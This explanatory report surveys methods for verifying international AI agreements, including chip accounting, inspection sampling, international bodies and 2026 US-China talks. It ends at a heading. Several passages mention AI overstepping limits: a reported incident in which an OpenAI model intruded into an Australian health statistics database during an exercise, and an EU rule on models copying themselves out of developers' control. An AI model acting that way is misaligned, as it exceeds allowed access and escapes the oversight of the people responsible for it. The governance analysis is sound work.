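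Cryptographic proof lets a company show that a statement is true without handing over the material behind it. Suppose that in March a company runs its model file through a mathematical procedure that produces a short string of characters, called a *commitment*, and sends the string to inspectors. The string does not reveal the file's contents, but changing a single number in the file would almost certainly produce a different string. If the company submits a file for testing in September, the inspectors can recompute the string to check whether it is the same file. Other techniques, described in Lawfare, let one side run an agreed program on its private data and share only the result, while assuring the other side that it used the right program and data.

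Checks can be built into infrastructure, meaning chips, cables or buildings. For instance, a *network tap* on the cables between chips could copy the data that passes through. Rival states could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for tests that neither would agree to run on the other's premises.

Each approach depends on the others. A commitment proves that two files match, but not that the file ever ran on the chips. A network tap can help establish that, provided no second cable bypasses it. An inspector in the building has to check for such a cable.

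### What works now and what needs new hardware

Three studies have assessed how much of this is feasible, and all three assume that a capable government is trying to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Harack and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers can split training among distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover that work.

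| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now, if inspectors can enter | chip counts, cameras, billing and power records, interviews |
| New devices around existing chips | network taps, tamper-detecting power meters, limits on data leaving a group of chips |
| New chips | built-in counters of computation that the owner cannot falsify |
| No good solution yet | examining all of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, detailed rules on AI in weapons |

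Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers achieved that figure with cooperative cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested the software on disguised work. Even 95 per cent accuracy could produce more false alarms than correct detections. If a site ran 1,000 large jobs, ten of them undeclared training, software that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds would flag nine or ten of the undeclared jobs and about 50 innocent ones.

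A cruder method might work better. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still send text to customers, but the groups could not exchange the volume of data that a large training run requires. Inspectors would have to check the cables but not see any code.

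Estimates of how long new equipment would take differ widely. Harack and colleagues think that devices placed around the chips might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate less than two years to design and test one type of secure processor that could sit beside existing chips. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility" for hardware that rival states could rely on. The estimates cover somewhat different devices, but they would probably be closer if people had built more of these devices and tested them by attacking them.

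New chips would take longer still. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough of the world's chips. During those five and a half to eight years, chip manufacturing may spread to more companies and countries and become harder to monitor. He suggests accepting equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA does with its seals, instead of waiting for equipment that prevents it.

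The studies reach similar overall conclusions. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, while detailed rules on AI weapons would remain very difficult to verify. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods for now. The studies share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each worked on two of the three studies, and both joined the expert roundtable behind the UN board's brief.

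Engineers have begun to build some of the equipment. Amodo is fitting a rack of Nvidia chips with network taps as a pilot. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips when the two sides have no processor they both trust. None of this is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. That seems right, since it is much easier to confirm that a data centre is shut down than to determine what a running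 one is computing.

### Inspecting a declared data centre

Suppose Country A declares a data centre with 100,000 chips under an agreement that forbids undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The declaration lists the chips, the large runs and the rest of the year's work. The company has sent the inspectors a commitment for each block of work soon after finishing it, so it can't later rewrite the records. If Country A's army rents some of the chips, a full list of users would reveal that, so the declaration might give only the size of those jobs.

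The inspectors then visit, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They leave cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. The host will worry about what else the inspectors see, such as how the company connects and cools its chips, or military equipment in the next room. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military sites now, so that inspectors would have less reason to go near those sites later.

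Next, the inspectors check whether the records account for enough of the chips' time. A site with 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The inspectors must therefore account for about 92 per cent of the year's chip-hours before they can rule out an undeclared run. If the records cover only 85 per cent, the chips may have been idle for the rest, and power meters can help to check this. The company will want to keep the details of these records private, because they show who its customers are, how often its experiments fail and when its next model is due.

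This accounting becomes much harder if developers can split a run among sites. Suppose Country A has 50 data centres of the same size. Their combined unexplained time would still have to stay below 69 million chip-hours, which is less than 0.2 per cent of their total chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart warn that small data centres, with around 5,000 chips each, could jointly carry out a large run. In 90 days, one such site could perform less than a sixth of 10²⁶ operations, but seven together could exceed the limit.

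The records may also be false, so the inspectors repeat some of the work. They divide the year's log into 10,000 equal blocks and choose 50 at random. For each block, the company provides the code, the data and the model as it stood at the start. A secure computer repeats the calculation and compares the result with the company's earlier commitment. An undeclared run just above the limit would fill about 8 per cent of the blocks, however the company had labelled them. The chance that all 50 blocks miss it is

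0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.015

So the inspectors would have a better than 98 per cent chance of choosing at least one disguised block while repeating only half a per cent of the year's computation. The check works only if repeating a disguised block reveals it, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem. The same job can also produce slightly different numbers each time it runs, so the inspectors must allow small discrepancies, and a cheat could try to hide within them.

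Recomputation is the most demanding check for the host because it involves the company's most valuable secrets, which are its code, data and model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the work on computers cut off from all outside networks. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe would serve the same purpose. Both sides would have to be convinced that neither could steal anything from it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

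If the agreement also requires tests before release, the secure computer could run them on the company's model and confirm that the company later released the same file. The tests would then be the weak point. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as in its early stages, so inspectors might correctly confirm that a model had passed a test that missed its dangerous abilities.

Finally, the inspectors report that the records are consistent, that they are inconsistent, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Country A will want the report limited to that finding, because rivals who knew how far a run stayed under the limit would also know how powerful the next model might be. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a rival could still work out a laboratory's schedule by combining these limited findings with satellite images, power use and hiring records.

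Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears such inferences provides less data, its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying, and the rival demands more access. Better AI analysis makes both detection and spying more effective. He proposes designing each channel so that the host can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a state. Proof-based methods might break the circle by giving a reliable answer from very little data, but until someone has tested them under attack, a cautious government will assume that they leak information.

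### Choosing which sites to inspect

An international body could hardly do all this at every site, so it might choose sites at random, just as inspectors can choose buildings within a site. Suppose Country A declares 50 data centres, two of which are in breach, and the inspectors visit ten. The chance that they miss both is

40/50 × 39/49 ≈ 0.64

They therefore have about a 36 per cent chance of picking at least one site in breach. If they visit 25 sites, the chance of missing both falls to 25/50 × 24/49 ≈ 0.24, so the chance of picking at least one rises to about 76 per cent.

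Inspectors may visit a site in breach and still miss the problem, for example by counting every chip correctly but accepting a false record. If each visit to such a site uncovers the problem only half the time, the chance of detecting at least one breach is about 19 per cent with ten visits and 44 per cent with 25.

Repeated inspections help if the breach lasts. If the inspectors drew ten sites afresh each year for five years, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two. Repeated draws would work well against a stock of chips that the company uses for forbidden work year after year. They would be much less effective against a single three-month training run, because the developer could finish the run and copy the model before the next draw.

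Governments have to judge for themselves how many visits are enough, because probability alone cannot settle the question. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from a natural tremor, but each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific result. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

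### Data centres that nobody has declared

These percentages apply only to declared sites. If Country A left a fifty-first data centre off its list, inspectors could visit all 50 declared sites and still miss it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore treats unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as separate violations, and includes methods that need little or no access from the suspected country.

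Satellites and power records may reveal large hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis that found it possible to detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, but warns that the figure comes from a single analysis and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so finding sites of that size would be useful. However, several smaller sites could do the same work together.

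Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. The method resembles the accounts nuclear inspectors keep. Suppose manufacturers have delivered a million chips to Country A. Inspectors find 960,000 at declared sites and see proof that the country's companies scrapped 25,000. The remaining 15,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in just over six months, so the inspectors have a reason to ask where they are.

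This depends on good records of who bought the chips and where they went. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on the location, users and uses of American chips that could be in place in about a year, and suggests they could also help monitor an international agreement. But American export checks would not cover chips that Chinese companies make and sell in China. For those, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories or their sales records.

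### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those states have managed with nuclear weapons. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete early system that governments could quickly extend once they had the political will. The comparison fits chips, which are physical, expensive and made in few places, better than it fits models.

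Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory check would not reveal the copy as it could reveal eight kilograms of missing plutonium. A country could train a model under full inspection and then give a copy to its intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model inside one closely watched data centre. But a government that controls the building may be able to defeat the security unless foreign monitors are there too. Late detection is also far less useful once a model has been copied, which is why Daley wants monitoring during training.

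The computation needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that requires 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would require 10²⁶ in two years, and soon afterwards a developer could train it without a declaration. Daley notes that developers can also improve a model's performance without a new training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

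Thresholds can also become too low, because companies keep training with more computation. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that to 10²⁶. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the computation used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Growth at that pace would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months. A fixed limit would therefore burden more and more ordinary developers while missing efficient models with dangerous abilities. Someone would need the authority to revise the limit often, and a state that objected to a growing mandate would probably object to those revisions.

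AI companies do not always have to show their evidence even to their own governments. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the computation that companies report. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

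Chinese regulators have more power over companies there. They can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, as analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express. But China's rules do not give independent evaluators an ongoing presence in a laboratory while a model is being trained, and they might not cover models that a company never offers to the public.

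Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the planned channel to work, Washington and Beijing would first need domestic systems that require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. Inspections would require much broader laws, including a duty to keep tamper-evident records all year.

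## Existing international AI bodies and their powers

The European Commission is the only international body dealing with AI today that can compel a developer to hand over evidence about a model. The others rely on information from governments and companies, and most cannot require anyone to provide it. No existing body has an explicit right to send inspectors into a data centre to check what a state has declared about its AI.

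### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General nominates them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The Assembly set no end date for the panel, so it is a standing body.

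The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The General Assembly resolution that created it requires its annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments to limit the size of training runs. No state has to give it information, and it cannot demand a company's records, enter its premises or judge a government's compliance.

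The resolution also restricts both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. This boundary is awkward because an army and a bank can rent the same chips and run much the same models. The panel's experts can study how well a model finds flaws in civilian software, but they would not be able to study how an army might use the model.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. At each session, the panel presents its report and the two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. Their summary is not binding, so the Geneva session could not have created any obligations. In 2027 governments are due to seek common understandings on their priorities for AI governance. These could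 become the basis for an agreement, but the Dialogue has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

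Signing the convention does not oblige a government to carry it out. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

Unlike the UN resolution, the convention requires each government to report on how it is carrying out the treaty, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, a periodic meeting of government representatives supported by the Council of Europe's permanent staff. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help governments settle disputes, but it cannot order a government to produce documents, send inspectors or impose a penalty. The convention leaves close supervision to the independent domestic authorities that each government must have.

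The convention's exemptions matter more for frontier AI than the weakness of its conference. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

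Most of what inspectors would want to check about a training run happens before release. If Country A were a party to the convention, it could leave the run it announced in March out of its report on the ground that the company was still doing research, although the exception for testing could matter. OpenAI said that its model intruded into the Australian health statistics database in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A lawyer could argue that an exercise capable of reaching a health database might interfere with people's privacy and so falls under the convention. Another could reply that nobody expected the model to leave the exercise. The convention gives no outside body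 the power to decide between them.

### Company reports and joint tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a reporting scheme for companies. In 2023 the G7 governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a common questionnaire on how companies follow it. The questions cover how a company identifies risks, protects its models from theft, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Twenty organisations answered in the first round.

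The OECD has a permanent staff, but they have no mandate to check whether companies' answers to its questionnaire are true, and a company that ignores the questionnaire suffers no penalty. The voluntary reports under the Biological Weapons Convention have similar weaknesses. The OECD scheme has an advantage over them because the OECD publishes the answers, so a journalist or a competitor can compare what a company wrote with what it did. But the companies report on themselves, and their governments make no commitments under the scheme. Even if every answer were honest, Country A's neighbours would learn little about whether Country A was keeping an agreement with them.

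National AI safety institutes come closer to verification because their staff test models themselves. Ten institutes or equivalent bodies formed an international network in November 2024, representing Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

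The network has no treaty and no right to demand access to a model. Its members can study models that anyone may download, and individual institutes can arrange with companies to test others before release. In their first joint exercise, several members tested Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the result. This would be a serious problem for an inspectorate, because a government accused of releasing a dangerous model could run a slightly different test that the model passed. The network's work on common testing methods may therefore be its main contribution to any later agreement, even if it never acquires powers.

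### The European Commission as the hard case

The European Commission is a permanent body that acts for 27 countries, and their governments have given it binding powers over the companies that make general-purpose AI models. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that governments will never give an international body such powers.

The powers come from the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. If the company in Country A wants to sell its new model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵-operation threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. On Country A's 100,000 chips, the run would pass that threshold in about three days. The company planned a run 30 times as large as the threshold, so it would know from the start that it would have to notify the Commission.

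The company must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. If the Commission doubts that the company has done this, it can demand documents. If the documents are inadequate, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model through a software interface, or to its source code. A panel of scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. The UN panel, by contrast, has no body to alert that could inspect a model.

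If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026, it has also had the power to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion, and one with a turnover of €100 million could owe €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

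A voluntary code of practice, which most large American developers have signed, sets out how companies can meet these duties. It gives a company two days to file a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which the model copies itself out of the company's control. The channel between Washington and Beijing has no published deadlines for reporting incidents.

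The Commission's powers also have limits that matter for verification. The AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and it largely leaves out research before a model reaches the market. A company that kept a powerful model for its own internal work might never come under these rules. The Commission can therefore learn far more about models sold in Europe than about models never offered there. The articles on general-purpose models also give it no explicit right to enter a data centre and count chips.

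### Why other countries cannot easily copy it

The Commission can supervise companies because its member states have already accepted an unusual legal order. An EU regulation is law in every member state as soon as it applies, without national parliaments having to pass it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States could pass an implementing law that lets the president refuse inspections. If an EU member state wrote a similar exception to the AI Act into its law, its courts would have to set the exception aside.

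EU member states cannot refuse the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary system for judges. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. An AI body would have no comparable payments to withhold. Its members would have to collect any penalty themselves, probably through trade measures that would hurt them too.

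European governments built this system gradually, beginning with coal and steel in 1951. They gave up control over some of their affairs in exchange for access to each other's markets and a vote on common laws. A state that dislikes one regulation therefore has to weigh it against everything it would lose by leaving. A separate AI treaty would offer much less, so a member that disliked an inspection would lose less by leaving.

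Europe has an older inspectorate that looks more like what the signatories of the September 2026 Call might want. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the Commission's inspectors have access at all times to the people who handle civilian nuclear material and to the related places and data. If a state resists, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order. France accepted these inspections in its civilian plants even though it would soon have nuclear weapons. But the treaty exempts material for defence needs, and it relies on the same court as the AI Act.

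Other governments could copy part of the European approach without the legal order. Any country with a large enough market can require foreign companies to hand over test results before selling a model there. American developers comply with EU rules mainly because they want European customers, and their own government never had to agree. The Commission gets information about some American models this way, but the United States gets nothing in return, and nobody learns what the American government is doing with AI. The requirement would also not affect a Chinese laboratory with no plans to sell in Europe. The states that signed the Call want assurance about the most powerful systems, wherever they are, and market access rules cannot provide it for systems that are never put on the market.

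### The United States and China, September 2026

China's commerce ministry announced that American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their economic consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side (CCTV, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

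At their summit in Washington on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Before the meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments published separate accounts that are almost identical apart from the forum's name. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In both accounts, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits",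 though the American text puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026".

Neither account obliges a government to report any particular event. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

A lack of time may explain some of this. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that the September talks had been very rushed and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. According to its commentary, reposted in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. Yuyuan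 Tantian also called for consequences for a government that failed to report. A telephone line would then come with an obligation to report incidents, which is more than either government has publicly proposed.

American specialists suggested different thresholds for an alert. According to VOA, Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into the Australian health statistics service would probably meet Triolo's threshold if it happened in China, but on OpenAI's account of the incident it would not meet Chan's.

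A low threshold would produce many messages about small incidents and might reveal weaknesses in a company's security, while a high one could delay the first message until the hospital had already closed. The other government also might not believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government that received an explanation over a hotline would want logs or other evidence to support it.

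### From Shenzhen to the planned November exchange

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out his hopes for the next talks. He expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found no public statement on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert. China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing.

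Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told American television that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A little later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, which quotes both remarks.

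The two versions promise different things. If a general orders an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the order complies with the second version, because a human took part in launching the operation. It breaks the first, because the drones then make military decisions without human involvement. No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, so outsiders can't tell which version the presidents accepted, or whether Xi would describe it in either way. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the wording.

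Even a carefully worded version of the understanding would be very hard to check. A foreign inspector would find little evidence of whether a commander really considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, and armies would keep the relevant records highly secret. The understanding may still be useful, because officers in both countries can cite it when arguing against handing decisions to software, and diplomats can build on its wording. But it isn't yet a commitment that a review body could examine.

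Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* noted that he had also told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations. In September, by contrast, he had wanted to leave the technology alone. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quoted Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, who thought the year's three summits had served a Chinese aim of "dragging things out" and continuing to talk.

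The Shenzhen meeting was not the promised exchange between the negotiating teams. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Neither government is known to have published an outcome, an alert threshold or the name of an office that would answer the call.

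Holding these talks within the trade consultations gives them senior leaders who already know each other and meet often, but the weakness of this arrangement is that it exposes the talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and the following week Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If it collapses, the officials responsible for warning each other about a runaway AI system will also be conducting the trade dispute. Xi and Trump are expected to meet again in Miami in December, so they may settle some of these details themselves.

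VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He also said dialogue could work as a confidence-building measure. Even if he is right about the limit, the two governments could still name a contact office and agree on a few sample incidents, which would require no inspections and reveal no secrets about how either country builds its models.

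### China's proposed organisation

China has also proposed a permanent institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. They presented it as a place to coordinate development plans, rules and technical standards, and to help poorer countries share in the technology. Neither leader proposed that it inspect anyone or require members to report their training runs.

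The proposal could appeal to governments that care more about access to AI than about checks on it. It would be less useful to governments that want to know what Chinese laboratories are doing, unless the members later added a power to request that information. China has also been careful not to present its initiatives as a replacement for the UN. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington marked a change of policy, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

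### The bodies compared

| Body | Permanent? | Who must report? | Can it judge or enter? | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | yes | nobody | no | military AI, policy prescriptions |
| UN Global Dialogue | annual meeting | nobody | no | military AI |
| Council of Europe conference | periodic meetings with permanent staff | governments that have joined | can discuss and recommend, cannot enter | defence, national security, most research before release |
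| OECD reporting framework | permanent staff | nobody, companies volunteer | no | no formal exclusion of checks, but no mandate for them |
| Network of AI institutes | continuing, without a treaty | nobody | can test models it has access to | no binding powers to limit |
| European Commission | yes | companies | can judge and fine companies and demand access to models, no explicit right to enter data centres | military and national security uses, most research before release |
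| US-China dialogue and channel | occasional talks, staffing of the channel unknown | no published duty | no | nothing published |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | proposed as a permanent body | no duty in the 2025 proposal | no such power in the 2025 proposal | nothing specified in the 2025 proposal |

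## Proposals for an AI inspectorate and a staged route to it

The most detailed draft treaty for an AI inspectorate would let inspectors into every large data centre in its member states, but the United States and China could each veto a search for a hidden one on their own territory. The two governments could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to accept a fixed number of inspections, as European governments did in 1986. They would probably have to take several smaller steps first, and specialists disagree about whether there is time.

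### Four designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until this is safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

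The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required a report. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s working at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a single group of chips below the limit would be of little use for a banned run.

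*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would still let companies carry out very large training runs under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development.

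Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases. National institutes would test frontier models, develop their network, agree on safeguards through the AI summits, begin monitoring compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology.

Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to states with certified regulation resembles an earlier idea from Robert Trager and colleagues. Their paper *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. The organisation would check whether a country had adequate laws and a competent regulator, and leave the regulator to check the companies. Member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and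 could stop selling it chips.

| Design | Members | What starts a review | What reviewers may see | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | as many states as possible, led by the United States and China | a planned run above 10²² operations, or a suspicion | code, data and chips at declared sites, and suspected sites if the council agrees | loss of chips, economic sanctions, force as a last resort |
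| Conditional treaty | states working through a network of AI safety institutes | training above a compute threshold | the model, information security and governance | a pause in development |
| International AI Agency | allied institutes at first, other states later | phased monitoring of agreed safeguards | data centres, in the last phase | loss of access to advanced chips |
| Jurisdictional certification | any state | a check on the state's regulation | laws and regulators | barriers to trade in AI goods and chips |

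Jurisdictional certification would be the easiest design to start, because ICAO and the IMO already audit governments similarly and the reviewers would see few secrets. But a government could supervise its companies well and still run a secret military project, which a scheme for civilian AI would not cover. The sanction is also hard to use against the countries that matter most, because a small country that refused American or Chinese goods made with AI would hurt itself far more than it hurt the United States or China.

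The proposals also differ on which training runs are large enough to regulate. Among those Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest threshold is 10²¹ operations and the highest initial threshold is 10²⁵. A training run using all 100,000 chips in Country A's data centre would pass the lower threshold in 25 seconds and the higher one in about three days. An inspectorate using the lower threshold would have to deal with universities and small firms as well as frontier developers.

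If safety institutes could order a pause, the treaty would also have to specify whether developers must prove a model is safe or the institutes must prove it is dangerous. Righetti, a researcher quoted in the review, wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. He points out that a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Two other researchers, Miotti and Wasil, think developers should have to provide affirmative evidence of safety. Britain's institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. With today's tests, a strict duty to prove safety could therefore stop almost every large training run, while a duty to prove danger would probably stop very few.

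### Who could veto an inspection

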